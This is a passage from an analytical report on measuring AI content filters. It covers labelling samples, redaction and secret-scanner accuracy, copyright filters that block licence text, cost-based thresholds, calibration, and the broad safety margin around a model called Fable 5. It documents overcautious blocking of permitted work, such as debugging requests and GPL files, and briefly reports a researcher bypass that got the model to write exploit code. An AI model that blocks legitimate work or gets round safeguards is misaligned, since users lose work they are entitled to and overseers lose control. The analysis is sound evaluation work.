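The amount of labelling this saves varies considerably. When Wei and colleagues estimated how many personal attacks remained visible on six Reddit forums, sampling by bins reduced the labels needed by 15% to 42%. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared the two kinds of sampling 1,000 times on a model that finds paragraphs about wages. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten bins reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014, but that of the precision estimates only from 0.045 to 0.036.

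Reviewers can also sample suspicious items more often within each bin, then give them less weight in the total to keep the estimate unbiased. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested this on classifiers with known errors in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave about a ninth of the mean squared error of 100 random ones. On a breast cancer dataset, the error was about 60% of that from random sampling. These gains depend on having a score that helps identify mistakes, and the digit classifier's mistakes were ten times as common as harmful requests at a base rate of one in 1,000.

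The Reddit study also shows why the operator should keep the flagged text. Wei and colleagues had incomplete records of removed comments, so they assumed that moderators had correctly removed every one as a personal attack. Their recall figures, from 10% on the politics forum to 84% on the legal advice forum, are therefore upper limits. Moderators of the legal advice forum also remove many comments for being off topic, so its figure is probably much too high.

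### When nobody may read the text

Many business customers buy AI services on the condition that nobody at the supplier reads what they send, so the supplier can count its filter's flags but can't label a sample. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tried to address this by training a second model to predict whether each of the filter's decisions was right. The second model sees the text and the decision, and is trained only on public data that people have already labelled.

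Researchers at Microsoft tested three filters on 13 public datasets. To imitate the change from test material to unfamiliar live traffic, they left out one dataset at a time, prepared the second model on the others, and tested it on the missing one. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instructions and ten labelled examples worked best. Someone who assumed that Granite Guardian, the weakest filter, was always right would have been correct 58% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether the filter was right 84% of the time. For the other two filters, the best versions of the second model raised this figure from 68% to 79% and from 69% to 83%.

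These results may not carry over to live traffic, which is mostly harmless. For Granite Guardian, two of the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 helped on 11 of the 13 datasets, but one of the exceptions was OpenOrca, the only dataset made up entirely of harmless text. The filter may have made few mistakes on OpenOrca for a second model to find, but a tool for estimating precision has to find those mistakes.

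The probabilities are also too unreliable to add up into an overall error rate. GPT-5.4 gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so Faulkner and colleagues tested probabilities from smaller models. Even the best of these differed from the observed accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, which is far too much to tell a precision of 2% from one of 17%. They therefore recommend using the method to rank decisions, not to measure overall accuracy. The best rankings let an operator accept 24% to 36% of a filter's decisions, depending on the filter, with at most 10% of those wrong. The operator could send the rest to a stronger model, or to human reviewers if some customers allow it.

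Some customers don't want even another model to read their text. For them, the researchers replaced each text with a fingerprint, a string of 3,072 ones and zeros with random noise added. This removed most of the benefit. Accuracy ranged from 0.5 percentage points lower to 3.1 points higher than it would be if the filter were assumed to be always right.

The alternative is to keep the text. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar capability, and lists finding and reducing false positives among its reasons. It logs all human access to the data. But the policy deterred some outsiders who might have checked the filter. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have retained its private questions. In September, Anthropic announced a system for business customers that stores the data in cloud infrastructure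 the customer controls, according to ITPro.

### Reviewers' mistakes and users' silence

Being allowed to read the text doesn't guarantee good labels. At least ten people judged each of the comments that Wei and colleagues used for their keyword filter, and a comment counted as toxic if half of them thought so. By this standard, 5.9% were toxic. A stricter standard would count fewer comments as toxic and lower the filter's precision, even though the filter had flagged the same comments.

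Reviewers' errors distort the recall estimate more. Suppose reviewers wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless items as harmful. Among the 994,900 unflagged requests in the first example, they would count about 995 harmless requests as misses, and the estimated recall would fall from 99% to about 9%. Harmful requests are so rare in unflagged text that most of the items reviewers label harmful would be harmless, as most of the filter's flags are. Reviewers will label few items harmful in a sample of unflagged text, so a second reviewer can check them all with little effort.

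Complaints are a poor substitute for labelling, though successful appeals do provide some labels. People don't report blocks they haven't noticed, and somebody who got help with a weapon won't report that the filter missed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company's own apps tell users when a weaker model has answered, while some other interfaces only record an event in the session. Users of those interfaces would probably complain less, even if the filter made the same number of mistakes there as in the apps.

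At first, the safeguard against work on competing models silently degraded answers, so users had no way of noticing it. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that invisible safeguards could be targeted more narrowly and had allowed it to launch quickly "with very few false positives". It also called this the wrong trade-off and began making the safeguard visible within days. Until then, users' reports could not have confirmed or contradicted the claim about false positives.

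### Filters that change during the count

An estimate of precision applies to one version of a filter. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and Anthropic suspended it three days later when the US government imposed export controls. It returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The retrained biology classifier followed in August. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions therefore describes a combination of filters that was in public use for only a few days.

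Outsiders may not learn of such a change. Repeating the 120 questions of the *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* probe every week would at least show that something had changed, but it wouldn't measure precision in live traffic.

An operator can do this more easily because it can record the filter's version with every decision and keep the samples separate. It can also reuse its labels, since a harmful request is still harmful after an update. If it runs the new version on the labelled items and weights them as before, it gets a first estimate of that version's precision and recall on the old traffic. This works only for as long as the operator may keep the text, which is 30 days in almost all cases under Anthropic's retention policy.

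## Measuring the damage redaction does to an answer

A filter that blocks a request withholds the whole answer, while one that redacts may remove anything from an unnecessary word to the one fact the user asked for. Counting flagged texts therefore gives little idea of the damage redaction does. A tester has to look at what the filter masked and what the user can still do with the rest.

### From candidate to mask

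A leak-prevention filter finds candidate spans, stretches of text that might be confidential. It classifies each one, masks or replaces those it flags as confidential, and passes the text on.

Some filters find candidates in one step and classify them in another. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that warns programmers when they are about to post a password or key in a public bug report. The extension finds candidates with 761 patterns. A small model then uses each candidate and 200 characters of surrounding text to classify it as a real secret or something harmless, such as a placeholder.

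OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a free model for finding personal data and secrets, with its first documentation dated April 22 (OpenAI, 2026). For each token, the model estimates the probability of each of 33 labels. Eight categories (people, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets) have four labels each, for the beginning, middle or end of a span or for a span of one token. The remaining label is for ordinary text. A decoder then picks the most likely valid sequence of labels, so that no span ends before it begins. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), operators can adjust the decoder to start spans more readily and make them longer, which catches more personal data but also masks more harmless text. Other software then masks each span, replaces it with an invented value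 or sends it to a person for review.

The example in OpenAI's announcement of the filter includes what looks like an over-redaction. In it, Maya Chen emails a colleague to confirm that a product launch is scheduled for September 18, 2026. The filter masks the names, phone number and email address, but also the launch date, which was the main thing the email was meant to confirm. It labels the launch date as a private date, which the model card defines as a date of birth or another date that identifies a private person, but a launch date doesn't identify anyone.

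The invented answer below, from an insurer's chatbot to an employee, shows how much the choice of mask matters. Only the customer's name, policy number, phone number and email address are confidential.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Joan Reed (policy 4471 9032, phone 020 7946 0123, joan@example.com) missed the 30 June deadline. Residents of Scotland have until 31 July, so she can still claim through claims@example.org. |
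| Correct masking | [NAME] (policy [ACCOUNT], phone [PHONE], [EMAIL]) missed the 30 June deadline. Residents of Scotland have until 31 July, so she can still claim through claims@example.org. |
| Two wrong masks | [NAME] (policy [ACCOUNT], phone [PHONE], [EMAIL]) missed the 30 June deadline. Residents of Scotland have until [DATE], so she can still claim through [EMAIL]. |
| Second sentence deleted | [NAME] (policy [ACCOUNT], phone [PHONE], [EMAIL]) missed the 30 June deadline. |

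With correct masking, the staff member still knows what to do. With two wrong masks, they know that the customer can claim, but not where or by what date. The last version is worse because it looks complete, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the customer had lost her claim.

### Why exact matches mislead

Evaluators usually score a redaction by counting how many of the filter's masks exactly match the confidential spans that people have marked. This method counts harmless differences as errors. If the annotator marked "Joan Reed" as one span and the filter masks "Joan" and "Reed" separately, exact matching records two false positives and one false negative, although the name is completely hidden.

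Exact span matching ignores differences that matter. A mask that leaves out the last digit of a phone number counts as a complete miss, the same as no mask. A wrong mask over one word counts the same as one over a whole paragraph. Counting masked tokens instead of spans would fix some of this, but a long postal address would weigh more than a short password.

A filter's score also depends on whether its masks must have the right label. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) scored the same masks twice, once requiring only the right span and once requiring the right category as well. For one version of Mixtral, an open language model, precision fell from 93.7% to 78.5% under the stricter rule. Someone who only wants to hide the data can ignore wrong categories, but a reader who sees a company masked as a person may misunderstand the sentence. Garza and colleagues also found models adding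 masks where there was nothing to hide, such as a name placeholder after "Thank you for your interest". The reader loses no information there but might think the filter had removed something.

Errors remain even under more forgiving scoring. *REDACT* (2026), a collection of test records in 25 languages, gives credit for partly overlapping spans, but the highest-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 of only 0.636. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect.

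### The R-Score

Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, propose a measure that gives partial credit and doesn't depend on the length of an item. Their annotators sort text into mandatory items, which a filter should always mask, context-dependent items, which it may mask or leave, and the gaps between them, which it should leave alone. The score is

R-Score = total coverage of mandatory items / (number of mandatory items + penalties for partly masked context-dependent items + penalties for wrong masks)

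- A mandatory item adds the share of it that the filter masked to the top of the fraction, and 1 to the bottom.
- A context-dependent item adds nothing if the filter leaves it alone or masks all of it. If the filter masks part of it, the unmasked share goes on the bottom.
- A wrong mask, meaning one in a gap, adds 1 to the bottom. It adds 2 if it covers the whole gap between two items and the gap is at least three characters long.

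(If a document has no mandatory items, the context-dependent items that the filter masks can earn credit instead.)

In the invented answer, correct masking covers all four mandatory items and scores 4/4. The version with two wrong masks scores 4/(4 + 1 + 1) = 4/6, or 0.67. If the filter instead wrongly masks the 31 July deadline and everything between the customer's name and her policy number, the name and number merge into one long mask. This second mistake covers a whole gap, so it adds 2 to the denominator instead of 1, and the score falls to 4/(4 + 1 + 2) = 4/7, or 0.57.

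The merged mask makes the reader lose only the word "policy", while masking the claims address leaves them with nowhere to send the claim. The R-Score still penalises the merged mask twice as heavily, because it measures how cleanly a filter separates items, not how much the reader needs the words between them.

The R-Score also mixes leaks with over-redaction. A filter that masks four of six mandatory items and nothing else also scores 4/6, though its fault is leaking two items. And if the annotators had labelled the July deadline and the claims address as context-dependent, the useless version of the answer would have scored 4/4. An operator worried about over-redaction should therefore report wrong masks and masked context-dependent items separately, alongside the R-Score.

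### Where people disagree about what to mask

RedactionBench has 200 documents, including leases, medical notes and server logs. Brynjólfsson and colleagues based 101 of them on real documents and generated the other 99. Of the 35 models they compared, the best small one was Privacy Filter, with an average R-Score of 0.58. Large general models that could edit the documents with software tools did better, led by Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.71 and GPT-5.4 at 0.66. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

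The researchers also asked 85 American adults with university degrees to redact extracts from some of the documents. The participants masked mandatory items 89.4% of the time and left safe text alone 94.1% of the time. They masked context-dependent items 47.7% of the time, but some people masked nearly all of these items and others hardly any, so the average reflects disagreement between participants more than uncertainty shared by all of them. Some extracts already contained masks, which slightly influenced participants' choices, so the percentages don't reflect entirely independent judgements.

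On 48 of the benchmark's documents, the participants' most common choices scored 0.77, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.4 and 0.64 for Privacy Filter. People lost points mainly by masking too much or misplacing the boundaries. So a model can beat the combined human score and still mask things that many individual users would want to see.

This disagreement makes a single precision figure hard to interpret. The analysis of disagreement covered 590 mandatory items and 1,928 context-dependent ones. A filter that masked all of them and nothing else would have 100% precision for someone who wants every context-dependent item hidden, but only 23% (590/2,518) for someone who wants them all visible. A precision figure is therefore useful only to an operator whose policy on context-dependent items resembles the annotators'.

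### What Privacy Filter's scores mean

Published figures for Privacy Filter vary about as widely as that example suggests. OpenAI tested it on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic text dataset. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the filter on 32 other benchmarks without further training and required exact matches.

| Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: PII-Masking-300k | 94.0% | 98.0% |
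| OpenAI: the same with corrected labels | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Uppala: AI4Privacy, synthetic personal data | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Uppala: financial documents in English | 63.8% | 49.0% |
| Uppala: customer support in English | 46.2% | 84.1% |
| Uppala: medical consultations | 32.4% | 81.8% |
| Uppala: legal questions | 31.4% | 81.4% |

The first two rows show how much faulty labels can matter. When de Bourcy and colleagues reviewed cases that the benchmark marked as errors, they found that the filter had often been right. Correcting the labels cut the share of masks counted as wrong from 6.0% to 3.2%.

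Uppala advises engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%" outside finance. Those figures are actually one minus precision, and they're too low for medical and legal text, where about 68% of the masks failed to match.

Some of those masks probably hid the right item with slightly wrong boundaries. On RedactionBench, medical and legal documents were among Privacy Filter's best categories, with R-Scores of 0.74 and 0.78. The R-Score is normally lower than F1 for the same masks, so a more lenient formula can't explain the contrast with Uppala's F1 of about 0.46. But Uppala used synthetic consultations and questions, while RedactionBench used forms and records. Partial credit and the lack of a penalty on context-dependent items must also have raised the R-Scores, but nobody has measured by how much by scoring the same masks both ways.

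Someone with labelled examples from their own work can avoid much of this uncertainty. Uppala trained an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, on customer-support text in French, German and Spanish. With only 100 labelled examples per language, it beat the untrained Privacy Filter on F1, for instance by 0.756 to 0.620 in French.

Many researchers accept low precision on purpose. *ASIRF* (2026), which tests another redaction system, prioritizes recall because a missed value is a severe compliance failure and a wrong mask a mild one. This argument is strong when a company sends records to an outside supplier, because it can't take back a leak but still has the originals if the masks remove too much. The argument is weaker for a chatbot's answer, because the user never sees the original. De Bourcy and colleagues also warn that in medical, legal and financial work, excess redaction can remove context that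 people need for review or later decisions.

### Counting the facts that survive

In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measure damage by counting facts instead of masks. They took 514 texts, mostly emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and listed everything a reader could infer from each one as short statements, or propositions, for a total of 8,053. One email about financing a block of flats, for example, yields separate propositions for the number of flats, the town and the month when the land purchase closes.

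Each text comes with a security policy that determines which propositions are sensitive. After a model redacts the text, GPT-4.1-mini judges which propositions a reader could still infer. Security is the share of sensitive propositions that a reader can no longer infer, and utility is the share of harmless ones that a reader still can. If each proposition is treated as one item, security corresponds to recall and utility to one minus the false-positive rate. The judge was wrong about 1.5% of the propositions that the text still supported and 2.6% of those it no longer supported, too few to affect the main results.

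Jeon and colleagues compared masking sensitive content with having a model rewrite the text to remove it. They also had the model rewrite its own output a second time. These are the results for GPT-4.1.

| Method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 36.4% | 82.0% |
| One rewrite | 68.2% | 55.1% |
| Two rewrites | 77.0% | 44.4% |

Masking removed little more than a third of the sensitive facts, because readers can infer many of them from the unmasked words. Rewriting removed far more, but by the second round it had also removed over half the harmless facts. Two rewrites by GPT-5-mini achieved the highest security of any model, 80.9%, but left only 37.6% of the harmless facts.

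Readers can also miss what a rewrite has removed, because the text is fluent and no mask marks the gap. Another model rated GPT-4.1's output after two rewrites at 93.2 out of 100 for readability, compared with 89.1 for the masked text. The rewriting model also introduced some falsehoods. In one check, 3.4% of the propositions in the rewritten texts had no support in the originals, for instance where the model had changed a person's name from Patti to Alice.

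In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) reached the much more optimistic conclusion that redaction does little harm to a text's usefulness. They trained classifiers on original texts and tested them on redacted ones. One task was to predict from European Court of Human Rights documents whether the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated. These documents contained an average of 86 private items each, counting dates and the names of people, places and organisations.

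The best classifier scored 0.86 on the original text and 0.86 when masks named the category of each private item, such as [PERSON]. It scored 0.85 when random characters replaced the items and 0.84 when a row of Xs did. Across three classifiers, redaction lowered the score by at most 0.03. Documents with more private items were harder to classify, but by about the same amount with or without redaction.

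Redakto and RedacBench seem to disagree mainly because they define usefulness differently. A long document can lose many details without changing a classifier's yes-or-no verdict, while RedacBench counts every lost fact. In Redakto's other task, which is to sort doctors' remarks by purpose, redaction turns "this is a 54-year-old female" into "this is a [DATE] female". A program can still tell that the doctor is introducing a patient, but another doctor would want to know her age.

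The redactions differ too. Redakto's test masked four kinds of item, and Saha and colleagues filtered out spurious detections first, which would have removed some over-redaction. RedacBench's policies cover subjects as broad as a company's strategy. Its most damaging results come from rewriting, while masking alone preserved 73% to 85% of the harmless facts, depending on the model. A document could well lose a fifth of its harmless facts and still be easy to classify.

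An operator who redacts support tickets before a program sorts them should run a test like Redakto's on the sorting task. For a chatbot, RedacBench is the better test to follow, since a user might need any fact in the answer. But it counts every harmless fact equally, so the tester should also check whether the facts the user asked for are still there.

### Secret scanners

Secret scanners look for passwords, access keys and similar credentials, mostly in software. Many harmless strings look as random as a real key, so scanners can mistake them for secrets. The table gives results from three studies published in 2026. The first four rows are for bug reports that Rahman and colleagues collected from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

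| Scanner | Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | Bug reports | 6.8% | 100% |
| Gitleaks | Bug reports | 49.1% | 90.2% |
| TruffleHog | Bug reports | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| IssueGuard | Bug reports | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| IssueGuard | 178 real projects | 51.0% | 86.7% |
| Titus | Live web applications | 78.4% | 20.6% |
| Gitleaks | Synthetic test strings | 100% | 80–90% |

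Patterns alone had perfect recall only because the researchers used the same patterns to collect the test strings, so the test excludes any secret the patterns missed.

IssueGuard's precision fell from 92.5% on the bug reports to 51.0% on randomly selected popular projects. Based on the published averages, two changes contributed to the drop. Real secrets made up only about 2% of the candidate strings in the projects, compared with about 11% in the researchers' dataset, and the scanner's false-positive rate rose from less than 1% to about 1.8%.

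Other scanners' results vary just as much with the text they scan. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) found that Gitleaks raised no false alarms on 700 synthetic harmless strings, whereas about half its flags in the bug-report study were wrong. The two studies used different versions of Gitleaks, but synthetic harmless strings are probably also easier to classify. *Boundary-Mutation Testing* also shows that test design can distort recall. TruffleHog found none of the Amazon Web Services keys when they appeared alone and all of them when the matching secret key was nearby. The paper sensibly does not rank the scanners.

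Live web applications are harder for scanners. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on a reference set of 194 real credentials. One scanner, Titus, was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed about four in five credentials because it relies on context that disappears when developers compress their code. Another, SecretFinder, raised 1,402 false alarms. Even if it had found all 194 credentials, its precision would have been 12% (194/1,596).

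Some studies count only false alarms. *Argus* (2025) reports 635 from Gitleaks, 370 from TruffleHog and 131 from Whispers on ten popular GitHub projects. Whispers had the fewest largely because it checks fewer file types and programming languages, so its low count isn't evidence that it is more accurate.

There is still a good case for using these scanners. Rahman and colleagues asked 50 software workers to look for secrets in bug reports before posting them. Although everyone knew what to look for, 66% posted at least one secret without the scanner IssueGuard, which flagged the secrets they had missed. IssueGuard only highlights the text, so when it is wrong the user loses a few seconds.

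A filter that masks the string does more damage. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter can over-redact placeholders, sample credentials and hashes (strings that identify a file or a version of a program). If a chatbot tells a programmer which version to restore and the filter masks the hash, the instruction is useless. Technical text seems hard for Privacy Filter generally, since its lowest R-Score for any category was 0.23, for logs. That score reflects missed items as well as wrong masks.

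### Filters against copied text

Some AI companies also try to stop their models from reproducing existing works. Anthropic explains in *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* that this error generally comes from such efforts, not from a judgement that the content is improper. It acknowledges that the error also affects people who weren't trying to copy anything.

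Standard software licences are among the clearest false positives. A programmer who releases software under the GNU General Public License (GPL) is supposed to include the licence's full text, and the licence allows anyone to copy it word for word. A paraphrase wouldn't work because the exact wording has legal force.

*Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license* (mccoyb, September 2025) describes Claude Code's attempt to add the GPL v3.0 licence to a project. Claude Code first tried to download the licence, but the website rejected the request. It then began writing the text itself, and the filter blocked the output. When the user pasted the whole licence into the prompt, Claude Code could create the file. The filter may therefore be less likely to block text that the user supplied, though one user's experience isn't enough to establish this.

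The problem was still occurring in May 2026, when freedomben reported in *Tell HN* four blocks across three projects involving the AGPLv3, a related licence. In *How to turn this off?*, a user of Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies, made a similar complaint and attached a licence file. Cursor's staff replied that they couldn't disable the filter because the model's supplier runs it, and suggested using another model.

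Some users suspect that the filter singles out copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. gentic.news summarises a Reddit user's test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to reproduce eight licences but reproduced five permissive ones, including MIT and BSD. One of the eight, Apache 2.0, is also permissive, although the site describes them all as copyleft. Length explains the results at least as well, because a longer text gives a filter more copied words to detect. The MIT licence has fewer than 200 words, while the GPL has more than 5,000.

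These reports show that the mistake recurs, but not how often. Users also don't see every block. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the output filter stops a response before Claude has finished thinking or begun its answer, Claude Code retries the request. The user sees an error only if the filter stops the second attempt too.

A tester could request a fixed list of licences and out-of-copyright texts, several times each, and record what fraction arrive complete and unaltered. Partial credit like the R-Score's would be misleading, because a programmer can't use an incomplete licence. The tester should also record whether a programming agent finishes the rest of its task after a block, since a person can download the missing file in a minute but an agent working unattended may stop.

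## Setting the threshold

Where an operator should set a filter's threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Weighing the two errors

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Call the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a false negative C_FN, and assume that right decisions cost nothing. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the block is a mistake only if the request is legitimate. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

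p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrong block. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the filter should block anything with more than a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance of being harmful. If a miss is 999 times as bad, it should block anything above 0.1%.

With thresholds this low, most borderline blocks are mistakes. Of the requests with just over a 10% chance of being harmful, about nine in ten are legitimate. A well-set filter can therefore have low precision, but its operator must believe that missing a harmful request is much worse than blocking a legitimate one. If only 2% of a filter's flags are right, it makes 49 wrong blocks for each right one, so it does more good than harm only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a wrong block.

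The same reasoning applies to a change of threshold. In the invented example of 10,000 requests, lowering the threshold stopped 5 more harmful requests and 297 more legitimate ones. The change is worth making if a miss does more than 297/5, or about 59, times as much harm as a false positive. An operator can make this comparison without knowing the probability that any single request is harmful, though someone still has to decide whose harm to count.

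### Fixing one error rate

An operator who can't quantify the harm from each kind of error can instead cap one error rate and minimise the other. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this for a pair of Anthropic filters, one checking the input and one the output. They tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the filters could raise the false-positive rate for multi-turn conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points, and the rate for single questions could not exceed 5%. On OR-Bench, they could raise the rate by at most 5 percentage points.

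Capping the false-positive rate requires only scores that rank requests sensibly, and outsiders can check whether the operator kept to the cap. But a cap still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block. An operator who keeps the hypothetical filter's false-positive rate at 2% gives up 5 more correct blocks to avoid 297 more wrong ones, and so acts as if a miss were less than about 59 times as bad as a wrong block.

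A fixed cap also doesn't account for the base rate of harmful requests. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests causes about the same nuisance whether one request in 100 is harmful or one in a million, but it prevents far less harm in the second case.

### Scores that mean what they say

The cost rule compares a probability with a threshold, but a filter's score may not be a probability. If a filter is calibrated, about 70% of the items it scores at 0.7 are harmful, and the same holds for other scores.

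*Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026) tested calibration on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. It compared six general-purpose models, all small and somewhat old, with four dedicated filters. The results here are for the general models.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 |
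| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |

To compute the calibration error, Hu sorted each model's decisions into ten bins by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and the share of correct decisions in each bin, and averaged the gaps. Llama's error of 0.368 means its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 37 percentage points on average.

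The general models flagged an average of 32.9% of harmless items, excluding one test set on moral judgements, and all four dedicated filters flagged fewer. The filters' calibration error averaged 0.13 on test sets that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of its misses were items its developers didn't intend it to catch.

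A well-calibrated model can still be a poor filter. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors but missed more than half of the harmful items. If human reviewers handled the half of its decisions it was least confident in, 24.7% of the rest would still be wrong, compared with 8.4% for Gemma.

All six general models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, converts each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T fitted on labelled examples, and converts the result back to a probability. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and the correction reduced the models' calibration errors by factors of 2.8 to 6.0. With T = 9, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.62.

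Temperature scaling never moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so a filter with that threshold makes the same decisions as before. At other thresholds, the correction makes a large difference. For Llama, a corrected probability of 10% corresponds to a raw score of about three in a billion. Someone who considered a miss 9 times as bad as a wrong block, and so set the raw threshold at 0.1, would not be following the cost rule.

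Scores calibrated on a test set that is half harmful need correcting for live traffic. By Bayes' rule, the operator multiplies the odds from the test set by the odds of harm in live traffic. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, those odds are 1 to 999. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 on the test set, which become 99 to 999 in live traffic, a probability of about 9%. If missing a harmful request is 9 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should let this request through. If it is 999 times as bad, the filter should block everything that scores above 0.5. The correction optimistically assumes that live requests differ from the test items only in the base rate of harm.

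Hu also compares the models by expected cost per item:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the base rate, λ is how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and FA and Miss are the two error rates. Hu finds that OLMo has the lowest expected loss when at most 5% of content is harmful, while Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest in most other conditions. But the comparison seems to omit the option of using no filter. If 5% of items are harmful and the two errors are equally bad, the expected loss per item is about 0.12 with OLMo and 0.05 with no filter. With the error rates in the table, OLMo never has a lower expected loss than both Qwen2.5-32B and no filter, whatever the values of π and λ. False-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic than on these test sets, which would make all the models look better.

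### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a deliberately low threshold. Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity classifiers divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until the company can better identify trusted users |
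| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The blocked requests in the last two rows form the safety margin. They are probably harmless, but their chance of being harmful is still above the threshold. The cost rule produces such a margin whenever a miss is much worse than a wrong block. The margin also gives some protection against bypasses, because a user who gets only slightly past the classifier is likely to reach material that is probably harmless.

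Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that the priority was to release the model safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Most requests about biology and chemistry therefore went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. So the thermodynamics question in the 120-question probe was probably blocked on purpose, though it had looked like a classifier mistake.

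The cybersecurity classifier added when Fable 5 returned in July 2026 widened the filter's reach again. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After their report, export controls took the model offline in June. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging, even though Anthropic itself classes debugging as benign. Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

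Anthropic's tests suggest that blocking this behaviour did little to hinder attackers. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a miss does very little harm, and there is hardly any reason under the cost rule to interrupt programmers. However, the suspension had kept everyone from using Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Restoring access may well have justified some extra false positives, but that benefit is separate from preventing cyberattacks.

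### Testing the case for a wide margin

Anthropic argues that misuse of such a capable model could be catastrophic, and that a broad filter allowed it to release everything else sooner.

It is hard to base a threshold on a possible catastrophe. Suppose a wrong block costs a user $1 worth of time and a disaster would cost $10 billion. The filter should then block any request whose answer has more than about a one in 10 billion chance of causing the disaster. Nobody has the data to calibrate a score that finely, and if the damage estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, so is the threshold. A large enough estimate would justify blocking every request, including those in the more than 95% of sessions where Anthropic's filter doesn't intervene. The severity of the harm therefore justifies caution, but it can't determine how wide the margin should be.

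Considering the filter's total effect is more practical. If the filter wrongly interrupts 5% of a million sessions at $1 each, the cost is $50,000. That is worth paying if, over those million sessions, the filter reduces the chance of the $10 billion disaster by at least one in 200,000. Experts would disagree about whether it does, but they could at least discuss it. They should ask the same question separately about each step that widens the margin, because the requests added last are the least likely to be harmful.

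The harm from a single miss also depends on how much help an attacker needs. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker working on a weapons project has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If every step needs a detailed answer, the chance of completing 10 steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, and the chance of completing 20 is about 0.004%. A filter could therefore miss more than half of the requests and still stop nearly all long projects.

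The assumption that the steps are independent is the weak point, because a bypass that works on one question may work on the others. The researchers therefore concentrate on bypasses that work across a whole subject. This risk also suggests that a developer worried about catastrophe may gain more from making the filter hard to defeat repeatedly than from lowering the threshold.

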